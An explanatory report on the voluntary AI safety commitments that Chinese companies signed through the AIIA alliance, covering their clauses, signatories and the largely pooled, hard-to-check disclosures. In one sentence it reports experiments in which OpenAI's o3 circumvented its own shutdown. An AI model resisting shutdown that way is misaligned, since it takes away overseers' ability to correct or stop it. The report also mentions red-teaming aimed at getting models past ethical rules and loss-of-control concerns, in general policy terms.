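# AI safety commitments published through industry alliances: what companies disclose and whether it constrains them

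## What is an AI industry alliance, and why does it publish its members' safety commitments?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a short common text published by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). AIIA is an industry alliance, a membership body of companies, institutes and universities in one industry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that the signatories also included DeepSeek, a start-up whose models startled investors abroad a few weeks later. The signatories promised, among other things, to test models before releasing them and to tell the public where the models fall short. In July 2025, AIIA published descriptions of what signatories say they do to keep their promises.

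All of this is voluntary. Developers elsewhere have made similar promises, most prominently in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Governments approached the companies for those commitments, while in China an industry alliance did so and later asked the signatories to describe their practices. The credibility of those descriptions depends partly on who backs the alliance.

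### How AIIA is built

Chinese officials studied American, European and Japanese industry alliances before building their own. The Chinese alliances differ mainly in how much the state does. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the usual pattern. A government sponsor founds the alliance, gives it money and policy favours, and supervises its decisions. Some cities tie subsidies to taking part. In Hangzhou, for example, a company had to join the local technology alliance to qualify for certain research grants. By 2019 China had 190 alliances in AI alone, twice as many as in 2017.

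AIIA was founded on 13 October 2017. At the inauguration, Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said companies and institutes urgently needed to unite and improve the whole industry chain (Cheng, 2017, *China calls for AI alliance*). The NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator led the founding group. Their purpose was industrial policy, specifically carrying out that year's national AI development plan.

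The CSET study is dated because it uses a membership list from March 2020, but nobody has examined the alliance in the same detail since. AIIA then reported 630 members and named 567, of which 511 were companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. Although most members were companies, state-owned firms and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, the top tier, compared with 19 percent of the middle tier and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that the alliance would follow the central government's priorities where these differed from the industry's. They also traced public money through the alliance. The start-up iDeepWise won AIIA's medical AI contest in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

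The alliance has since grown, and by February 2026 it had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The safety commitments have 22 signatories, who make up at most about 1.5 percent of the membership. A low share is to be expected, because most members apply AI or sell related services. In 2020, only about 2 percent of the 158 companies that worked solely on AI were building general-purpose tools. By Singer's count, which is more relevant, most companies that produce powerful generative models have signed either the Chinese text or the Seoul one.

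### CAICT and CnAISDA

AIIA's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT drafted the 2024 Commitments and published them through the alliance. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. Wei Kai of CAICT heads the alliance's general group and is secretary-general of the ministry's committee for AI standards.

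Ministry officials give keynote speeches at the alliance's plenary meetings, and in February 2026 one of them, Gan Xiaobin, named stronger industry self-regulation among the ministry's priorities. Companies also have a channel to the ministry, which SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* describes as of April 2026. A preparatory body collects draft papers on AI standards, the mature ones can become sector standards under the ministry's committee, and AIIA links the companies to the ministry during the process. These ties make a text that AIIA publishes hard to classify, since the ministry has not ordered it but no signatory could mistake it for a private arrangement among competitors.

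Since July 2025 the commitments have also carried the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI Action Summit and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gave the first full account of it. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions: Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

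The British and American institutes test models. CnAISDA, as Singer and colleagues read it, exists mainly to speak for China abroad. Writing later in 2025 in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same researchers added that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Its standing with the government was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai identified this as the first public confirmation by an official. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

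At the same conference, CnAISDA's members launched a revised text, the 2025 Framework, with CAICT again in the lead. CnAISDA has no staff, so it can hardly check what 22 companies do, and any checking falls to CAICT.

### Commitments, disclosures, safety frameworks and laws

Writing on this subject often runs together four things that differ in what they oblige a company to do.

A commitment is a promise about how a company will act. For instance, signatories of the Chinese text promise to red-team their models before release, which means having specialists try to make them misbehave. A signature shows only that a company has made the promise.

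A disclosure is a published statement of what a company does to keep its promise. In the July 2025 publication, for example, 18 companies described 43 practices, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. A disclosure can be accurate but too general for an outsider to test.

A safety framework is a developer's own plan for judging when a model has become too dangerous and what to do then. DeepSeek published a summary of such a plan on 3 December 2026, and Liu (2026) describes how it works in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek assesses four risks (cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. The lowest tier is for models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone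 can download. An internal ethics committee must approve any model in the two higher tiers before DeepSeek releases its weights. For models in the highest tier, which match or surpass the frontier, the company must also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines. The common text signed in 2024 does not commit companies to a procedure this specific.

Despite their titles, neither the 2025 Framework nor the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* is a safety framework in the sense that developers use. The first is a set of commitments. The second, which the national standards committee TC260 issued in 2024, is guidance for everyone from governments to individuals.

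Legal duties apply to a company whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment. Under interim measures of July 2023, a developer that offers the Chinese public a chatbot or an image generator must register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that developers had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024, and likens the process to licensing. Registration involves tests for content and discrimination. This makes any disclosure harder to interpret, because a company can truthfully report a test it ran for registration as a way of keeping its voluntary promise.

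### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese title of the commitments contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English. The official English version of the 2025 Framework, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), translates the word in different ways. It translates an *anquan* team as a "security and safety" team and *anquan* of training data as data security, but uses "safety" in the association's own name.

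The difference affects what the companies are promising. In the English-language debate about frontier models, "AI safety" often means preventing severe accidents and misuse, up to the loss of human control. *Anquan* also covers ordinary cybersecurity, privacy and content control. CAICT's report covers biased algorithms, polluted training data, emotional dependence on chatbots, and experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model circumvented its own shutdown. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists the security of AI smartphones among CAICT's planned model tests for 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that when Chinese authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, the concerns included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

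Two of the promises in the Chinese text, on data and on infrastructure, cover work that any competent information-security department would already be doing. The five companies that joined in 2025 also reflect this focus on information security. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecommunications equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity. A signatory can do a great deal of *anquan* work without considering whether its model could help someone build a weapon, so a reader who takes "safety commitments" in the narrower English sense will overestimate what the signatories have promised.

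### Why publish?

The parties give trust as the first reason for publishing. The Chinese version of the 2025 Framework calls commitments to self-discipline key to winning the trust of society, while the English version calls them a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". Each version seems to have been written for its own readers. CAICT adds a practical reason in its 2026 report. Information about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences is scattered among companies, with no common platform for it, and most companies that run into a problem cannot draw on what others have learned. Publishing practices is one remedy. CAICT also wants tests to establish whether the disclosures are true, which in effect concedes that publication alone does not show this.

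Diplomacy is partly a stated reason and partly an inferred one. CAICT's notice on the 2025 launch presented the text as a sign of the industry's openness to the world and reported high praise from foreign colleagues at the conference. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backs CnAISDA chiefly because it wants a part in global discussions, and that the association offers one without binding rules that might slow Chinese developers. Singer also noticed that China tends to launch a domestic version of an international project before joining the international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 British summit. The venue is also consistent with a diplomatic motive. By 2026 the Shanghai conference had become, in the view of DigiChina's *Forum*, a crucial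 place for Beijing to promote its own model of AI development.

Access to foreign markets is another plausible motive, but there is less evidence for it. Yu Xiaohui's aims for the alliance in 2026 included supporting companies' overseas expansion and strengthening self-discipline, but he listed them separately. It is a natural inference that a published safety record helps to sell Chinese models abroad, but still an inference. Individual companies also have reasons to sign when the secretariat asks, because alliances have steered subsidies and investors towards their members and good relations with the ministry are useful. These reasons don't prove why any particular company signed.

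The most consequential inference is that the commitments are a trial run for regulation. Singer's evidence is a single precedent. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge, and Singer says this work became the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the inference is right, companies that help write the voluntary commitments are helping to write the law, which gives them a strong reason to take part. But the same sequence of events would have occurred if officials had planned the rules all along and used the pledge to prepare companies for them. A general AI law may provide a better test. In July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

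Other Chinese bodies have also issued joint commitments. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on personal data and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Baidu was among the companies taking part, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November CAICT led 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in a convention on agents. Its eight measures address cybersecurity as well as interoperability and faster deployment in manufacturing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

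### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | AIIA holds its inauguration |
| 2019–2020 | AIIA working groups draw up an industry self-discipline pledge |
| July 2023 | China issues interim measures that require registration of public generative AI services |
| May 2024 | Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| December 2024 | AIIA publishes the 2024 Commitments with 17 signatories |
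| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris |
| March 2025 | CAICT begins collecting signatories' practices, according to Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | CnAISDA's members launch the 2025 Framework; AIIA and CAICT publish the disclosures and list 22 signatories |
| July 2026 | Binding rules on human-like AI services take effect, according to Merits & Tree |
| November 2026 | CAICT and other founding organisations issue the convention on AI agents |
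| December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes a summary of its risk management policy |

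## What did the Chinese companies promise?

AIIA first tried to write a common promise for the industry on 31 May 2019, when it released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and gave its members and the public a month to comment. The 18-article draft called on companies, universities and research institutes to respect human dignity, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, settle who is liable for harm, and retrain people who had lost their jobs to AI. Almost none of this was specific enough for an outsider to check. *Translation* (2019), an English version with commentary from the American think tank New America, described the contents as relatively general and said it was unclear whether every AIIA member would sign a final version.

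Two articles of the pledge were more specific, and neither has an equivalent in the commitments that 17 companies signed on 24 December 2024. Article 5 required developers to ensure that people could supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, so as not to lose control of it. Article 18 made AIIA responsible for interpreting the pledge.

In other respects the 2024 Commitments are more concrete. Each of their six clauses covers one area of a developer's work. They set no deadlines or penalties, and although the signatories accept oversight by "all stakeholders", nobody has the task of hearing complaints. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes them as the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, though without binding enforcement. A breach therefore means only that a company has not done what it promised, and this is much easier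 to establish for some clauses than for others.

### Safety teams and risk management

The first clause requires a company to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up a specialised team to assess risks. A company that lacks either has broken its promise. But it can appoint whoever already runs information security, and it need not publish the leader's name or give the leader the power to stop a release. Authority matters because, as CAICT observed in its 2026 report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to a single business department, while managing AI systems also involves IT, research and legal staff. It added that a small department struggles to get a large group to act.

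The rest of the clause is looser. A company must define "realistic" risk baselines but decides for itself what is realistic. The Chinese wording, which CnAISDA published alongside the English in 2025, is looser still. It refers to baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求) but does not specify whose. CAICT's examples of how companies set limits differ widely. One is Alibaba's set of compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Another is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties a model's deployment to its level of risk. A company that followed either example could claim to have a baseline.

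The commitments also don't require a company to do anything in particular when a model falls short of its baseline. They contain no risk threshold (a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back). Singer suggested this was because red lines might have seemed too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

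Half a sentence in the first clause covers open-source releases, for which companies must adopt "appropriate" safety measures. Chinese products are especially competitive in this part of the market, as Singer noted, and developers have the least control there after release, since anyone can alter the model. CAICT conceded in 2026 that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source models, because harm can arise anywhere along a chain of other developers and users. "Appropriate" translates a Chinese word closer to "corresponding" (相应). Neither word specifies which measures to take, so a usage policy attached to the download might be enough, and only a company that took no measures would clearly be in breach.

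### Testing before release

The firmest duty concerning the models themselves is in the second clause, which requires signatories to red-team a model before they release or update it. The 2025 Chinese version is slightly stricter because it requires red-teaming itself, whereas the English version refers to tests by "simulation and red-teaming experts". Read literally, the duty covers every model and every update, including weak models and minor fixes. A company that released a model without any red-teaming would clearly have broken its promise.

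The company decides much of the rest, including whether to use its own staff or outsiders, how long they test and which risks they look for. The English version adds that they should test "rigorously", a word with no counterpart in the Chinese. For large models, companies must give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in areas such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test a model thoroughly in all these ordinary uses without checking whether it would help someone make a pathogen. The second clause also doesn't require the company to publish the results, or to withhold a model if testing finds a serious weakness.

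In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville argues that "red-teaming" has a strongly political meaning in China. Standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to these standards. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and defended the government's record, while Alibaba's named some but also praised official policy. Colville concluded that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant by "safety and security".

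The evidence shows only that a company can meet at least part of the second clause with tests for political content, and that ten signatories know those tests well. They may also have meant other kinds of testing. Politics is not among the clause's priority areas, and CAICT's 2026 report describes red-teaming more broadly. In that description, security specialists act as attackers and try to make a model leak information, get around ethical rules or cross red lines, often over several turns of conversation or by mixing text with images. Since neither meaning is binding, a statement that a company "conducts red-teaming" is hard to interpret unless the company also discloses what the testers were looking for.

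### Data and infrastructure

The third clause, on data, requires signatories to adopt data protection policies, deal promptly with data poisoning (the corruption of training data, for example by an attacker), encrypt operational data, and limit access to trade secrets and user uploads. An auditor could check most of this, including whether a company had breached the clause by leaving its users' files unencrypted.

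In the English version of the clause, companies undertake to ensure that their training data are accurate and reliable, which no developer can guarantee for text collected from across the internet. CAICT itself cites a Tsinghua University study that found 46.6 percent of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models to be polluted. The Chinese verb (把控) means something closer to "keep under control". Taken literally, the English wording would put every signatory in breach from the first day. A sensible reader will therefore treat it as a promise to make an effort, but it is unclear how much effort is enough.

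The commitment on training data goes beyond routine information security. CAICT points out that traditional data security rules often do not cover where training data come from or how developers clean them, so a company that applied only its existing rules would not have done everything it promised.

Under the fourth clause, companies must monitor the hardware and software on which they deploy AI and carry out regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points. They must also have an incident plan that sets out clear responsibilities. A company that ran no tests or had no plan would be in breach, but each company decides how often "regular" is. Companies must also report the vulnerabilities they find, but they may choose whether to report them to their own management, a regulator or the public.

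It is less clear whose deployments the fourth clause covers. CAICT describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own machine. By default, Ollama left a network port open without authentication, so outsiders could extract sensitive information or feed the system false information. Many users of an open model run it on their own systems, which its developer neither built nor controls. If the clause covers only a developer's own systems, it does not protect these users.

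### Transparency

The fifth clause is the basis for the disclosures of July 2025. In it, companies promise to disclose their safety measures without being asked. They also promise to explain what a model can do, which fields it suits and where it falls short, and to warn the public about potential risks. The Chinese version is again a little firmer, since it requires companies to publicly disclose (公开披露) a model's functions and limitations, while the English version has only "provide clear information".

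A company that released a model without describing any limitations would break this clause, since every current model has some. In CAICT's own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 percent of their outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30 percent. But the company decides how much detail to give and may put its warnings in a service agreement, where one line saying that answers may be inaccurate would arguably be enough. Companies do not have to publish test results, past incidents or the risk baselines they set under the first clause. An outsider can therefore see whether a company has disclosed something, but often cannot use the disclosure to check the other promises.

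### Frontier research, and the revision of 2025

In the sixth clause of the 2024 text, companies promised to advance research on frontier safety and share their findings with the public. They also promised to look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and embodied AI (AI that operates robots or other machines), and to develop AI that helps with pressing social problems. The clause sets no minimum for any of this. A company could keep it by publishing one paper on the safety of household robots, and would clearly break it only by doing no such research or keeping all of it secret.

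CAICT and its partners rewrote this clause for the 2025 Framework. Signatories would now have to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and prevent potential misuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI judged that the new text focuses slightly more on frontier safety, but noted that it does not define the risks. That judgment is fair as far as misuse is concerned. However, the new text drops the references to agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements", and no other clause refers to a loss of control. The 2025 Framework therefore contains less about loss of control than AIIA's 2019 draft did.

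The meaning of "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景) is also unclear. At the session where he launched the text, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the drafters probably meant to include such misuse. CAICT's 2026 report also calls chemistry and biology high-risk fields, but it applies the exact phrase to underground coal mines and the real-time management of power grids. A company that checked its products for use in mines could therefore claim, with some support from CAICT's usage, to have attended to high-risk scenarios.

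The new duty to prevent misuse is stronger than a duty to study it. Taken literally, it may be too strong for a company that gives its models away, because the company cannot supervise how others use them. As with the accuracy of training data, the duty is largely undefined until someone specifies how much prevention is enough.

CAICT still seems to be interested in agents, even though it dropped them. In its 2026 report, it warns that some software for building agents trusts local requests by default and does not check identities, which lets attackers gain privileges they should not have. CAICT also helped to draft the November 2026 convention on agents. According to 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), the China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting in response to a government policy document on agents that called for stronger self-discipline. At least nine signatories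 of the safety commitments took part.

The convention only partly fills the gap. The measures that ChinaTechNews lists include internal oversight of agents, but not a promise to investigate whether agents might become uncontrollable.

### The new seventh clause and the five old ones

The seventh clause, which is new, concerns international cooperation. Companies are to take part in global discussions of AI safety, exchange experience in identifying and reducing risks, and support science education and skills training. Some of this revives parts of the 2019 draft, which included public education, retraining and a promise to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. The clause seems hard for a large company to break, since sending a speaker to a conference abroad and running a training course would probably be enough to keep it.

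Concordia AI reported that the first five clauses remained unchanged. A comparison with the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 English text largely confirms this, since the edits don't alter what a company has to do. The fifth clause is identical. In the others, the "database" that users upload is now a "knowledge base", and penetration tests simulate "risk scenarios" instead of "risks". The most frequent change is from "safety" to "security and safety", for example in the description of the teams and of the risk baselines. This is more likely a change of translation than a shift in emphasis towards security, because both English words translate *anquan*.

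It is less clear who is bound by the revised sixth clause and the new seventh. In the 2025 Framework, the member institutions of CnAISDA make the commitments, not the companies. CAICT's 2026 report counts the 22 companies as signatories of the 2024 Commitments and gives no separate number for the Framework. It also describes the July 2025 disclosures as covering six commitments, not seven. If the companies are bound only by the 2024 Commitments, then none has clearly promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, and all 22 are still committed to studying uncontrollable elements in agents. The uncertainty also affects AI Frontiers' disputed claim that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

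### Who signed, and who did not

The official English list of signatories uses literal translations of some companies' names. DeepSeek appears as DeepQuest, MiniMax as Xiyu, and 01.AI as Zero One Everything. The table uses the familiar names, and its grouping is approximate because many Chinese technology companies train some models of their own.

| Type of company | Signed in December 2024 | Joined by July 2025 |
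|---|---|---|
| Leading developers of general-purpose models | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance), Zhipu | None |
| Other companies with large models of their own | 01.AI, 360, Ant Group, China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime | None |
| Mainly makers of specialised software, devices or security products | Fourth Paradigm, Megvii | Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |

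The scheme thus grew by nearly a third in its first seven months without gaining another leading developer. The duties on data and infrastructure are relevant to all 22 companies, but the promises to red-team models before release and research frontier risks mean much less for a company that mostly builds other developers' models into its phones or firewalls. In practice, therefore, fewer companies have accepted the more demanding promises than have signed the commitments.

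Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most conspicuous absence from the list of signatories. In January 2025 Singer named it, together with DeepSeek, as a company whose reasoning model could compete with OpenAI's o1. A year later, according to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed Kimi with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as having narrowed the gap with the leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year. The other three companies have signed the commitments. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which caused what DigiChina described as a firestorm among American policymakers.

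StepFun, another start-up that develops models, is also missing, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which leading scientists called for red lines that others can verify. Xiaomi and Oppo, which both took part in the convention on agents, are missing too. An absent company may test its models as carefully as any signatory, but it has made no promise under this scheme that anyone could hold it to.

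CAICT still counted 22 companies in January 2026. Later that year, companies made new promises on agents in separate pacts with different members. The July pact on agents and personal data, for instance, started with 31 signatories, including the delivery company Meituan, according to 凤凰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). The signatories must control risks wherever they collect, store or process personal data. Meituan is not one of the 22 companies, and signing the July pact does not commit it to red-team a model before release.

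## What have the companies disclosed about keeping those promises?

CAICT gave the 17 companies until 15 March 2025, less than twelve weeks after the signing, to explain how they were carrying out the 2024 Commitments. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked, among other things, how the companies had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to two American examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

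Both are safety frameworks as developers use the term, and they go further than anything in the commitments. According to CAICT's 2026 report, OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. It grades risk on four levels, and OpenAI may deploy a model only if the risk is medium or lower. A Chinese company that answered in this style would have stated when it would hold a model back, although nothing it had signed required it to.

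CAICT wanted only to compile best practices that could guide the rest of the industry. It had little reason to record which companies had no good examples to offer, so the exercise was poorly suited to showing which had kept their promises. Concordia AI nevertheless took the follow-up as a sign of serious intent, which seems fair, since AIIA could have published the signatures and done nothing more.

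In July 2025, about four months after the deadline, CAICT and AIIA opened a public website that listed the signatories and summarised what they do.

### Eighteen companies and 43 practices

CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices. The same report counts 22 signatories, so if all 18 were signatories, four did not take part. CAICT does not name them. Five of the 22 joined after December 2024 and may have had little time to respond, which may explain the gap. Only 17 companies signed originally, so on the same assumption, at least one of the five newcomers took part, as did at least 13 of the original 17.

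CAICT and Concordia AI both report 43 practices from the 18 companies, an average of 2.4 per company, or about seven per commitment. If every company had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. Either most companies wrote about only some of their commitments, or CAICT merged similar answers.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices, and CAICT calls them typical practices (典型实践). Neither phrase suits a set of statements by individual companies, and neither organisation matches any of the 43 practices to a company. Concordia AI also found the entries "relatively generic", without much detail on what individual companies do. CAICT therefore seems to have pooled the answers, although it could have printed a company's name beside a vague summary.

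Because each entry pools the companies' practices, it doesn't show what any one company does. For example, an entry saying that companies hire outside specialists to attack their models would be accurate even if only a few of the 18 signatories did so. A signatory that had never hired any would still benefit from the good impression, without having made a false statement about itself.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

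The lack of names has also allowed a dispute about DeepSeek. It was among the original signatories, but in 2025 Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that it was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the text that CnAISDA's members launched in July 2025. If they are right, one of China's leading developers declined, within seven months, to renew its promises.

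One objection is that there was no second round of promises for DeepSeek to miss, because the July text was only a plan for AIIA's future work and so no company had signed it. In any case, DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were keeping the first set of promises.

The documents support the objection as far as signatures are concerned. CAICT's notice of the launch, which the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reposted, attributes the Framework to the members of CnAISDA. The notice lists CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID as the institutions whose representatives presented the Framework. It does not name any company as a signatory, whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. Elmgren and his co-authors may have meant something else, such as which companies sent people to the launch, but their article does not list the participants.

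The Framework contains seven commitments, and the parties undertake to treat them as a code of conduct and to accept outside oversight. The plans for future work are in CAICT's notice, not in the Framework. The objection therefore goes too far in treating the Framework as only a work plan.

The remaining claim, that DeepSeek disclosed its practices in July 2025, is plausible but unconfirmed. At least 13 of the 17 original signatories took part, so it would be mildly surprising if any particular one had not, but neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's account names the 18 companies that did. The documents do show that DeepSeek had not withdrawn, because Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original 17. They give no reason to single DeepSeek out for failing to sign the revised text. If CAICT did pool the answers, even proof that DeepSeek submitted one would reveal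 very little about how it tests its models.

### What the entries cover

CAICT says the disclosures address all six of the 2024 Commitments, and it names five kinds of content. The organisation of safety teams (安全团队组织架构), risk management plans and risk baselines fall under the first commitment. Red-team testing methods (红队测试方法) fall under the second, on testing before release, and emergency response mechanisms (应急响应机制) fall under the fourth, on infrastructure. The list is open-ended, so the site probably covers other matters too, but CAICT gives only the headings for data, transparency and frontier research.

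Most of these items describe how a company is organised. This has some value, since a company cannot honestly describe a safety team it does not have. It is also the easiest kind of information to supply, because an organisation chart or an emergency plan rarely reveals anything embarrassing.

Evaluation datasets, which CAICT had also asked about, are not among the five. They would help an outsider more than an organisation chart, because anyone with access to the model could repeat the tests or see which dangers the company had left out. Companies have a good reason to keep some test questions private, since a developer can train a model to pass known questions. They could still have disclosed how many questions they use and which risks these cover.

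CAICT describes some signatories' work more fully in its 2026 report, though it does not present these descriptions as entries from the site. It chose the examples to illustrate good governance and thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for helping with the report, so the examples are likely to show these companies favourably.

Some of them also have little to do with whether a company's own models are safe. China Mobile's subsidiary in Fujian province, for example, combined large models, including Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, with smaller specialised ones to defend its network. CAICT writes that this made security work more efficient and much less dependent on technical skill. This is a use of AI for cybersecurity and provides no evidence about dangerous models, though a network operator may well regard it as *anquan* work and report it in good faith.

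### Can an outsider check them?

An outsider can check a company's description of how it keeps a promise only if the description includes at least one detail to compare with the facts: a named person who is responsible, a number, a date, a published document, a test method, or a threshold. This is a low bar, because one such detail makes only part of the description checkable, and that part may have no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

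*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores American companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. A grader could not apply such a rubric to a pooled summary, because it does not show which company should get the points.

The table applies the test to one example for each commitment, all from CAICT's 2026 report. For two commitments, CAICT describes no suitable practice by a signatory, and these are marked in the table.

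| Commitment | Example in CAICT's report | Features that help a check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | China Mobile issued guidelines on AI security risks, covering infrastructure and services | A named document, without a date or link | Who enforces the guidelines, and whether they can stop a release |
| Testing before release | None from a signatory | None | Which risks any signatory tests for |
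| Data | Ant Group helped to develop a way of finding polluted words in a model's vocabulary | A published paper and a method | Whether Ant Group uses it on its own models |
| Infrastructure | iFlytek audits code and runs penetration tests on its training platform, model interfaces and management pages | A test method, with the kinds of flaw it looks for | How often iFlytek tests, and what it has found |
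| Transparency | No signatory's account of a model's limits; the nearest example is a report by Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, on blocking over 930,000 low-quality AI items in 2024 | A number, a date and a published document | What ByteDance's own models cannot do safely |
| Frontier research | Ant Group's technology arm presented a detector for face-swapping fraud in December 2024, with accuracy above 98 percent | A number and a date | Which test data it used, and how the detector fares elsewhere |

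None of these examples includes a responsible person or a threshold, although the first commitment is to designate a safety leader and define risk baselines. Alibaba's list of compliance points comes closest to a baseline, but CAICT mentions only the subjects the list covers, not the level of risk Alibaba would refuse to accept.

CAICT says especially little about safety teams. It traces Microsoft's work on responsible AI to 2016, names a committee and an office that Microsoft set up, and cites the company's transparency report. It gives Tencent and Alibaba a single sentence, which says that they have also set up bodies for AI safety governance. That sentence has none of the six features. CAICT had asked signatories about their safety teams, so it may well know more than it has published.

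The gap is even wider for testing. CAICT's report explains how red-teaming and other safety tests should work, but the developers and research groups it cites in this passage, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, are all foreign. The report doesn't describe how any signatory tests its models, although CAICT had by then received red-team methods from signatories and counted them among the website's contents. This omission doesn't show that Chinese companies fail to test their models.

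Companies' disclosures about infrastructure security are more specific. Besides iFlytek's penetration tests, CAICT describes AI Infra Guard, a tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that looks for vulnerabilities in 30 AI components. An outsider could examine this tool because its name and coverage are disclosed. Companies probably give more detail here because they have been describing network security in specific terms for much longer than they have been describing the safety of language models.

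The Toutiao example shows a weakness of the test, since a precise figure can score well on it without addressing the commitment. Toutiao's figure meets three of the six criteria, more than any other in the table, but it concerns content that users posted on a platform, whereas the fifth commitment is about explaining a company's models.

Companies' own publications are not necessarily more specific. The principles in *AI for All Safely, Securely and Trustworthy*, published by ZTE, one of the five newcomers, include "Risk-based security control and management" and fostering a security culture among all staff. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show ZTE had neither. DeepSeek's policy summary of December 2026 is more specific, describing an ethics committee and risk tiers, but DeepSeek published it outside the alliance's scheme.

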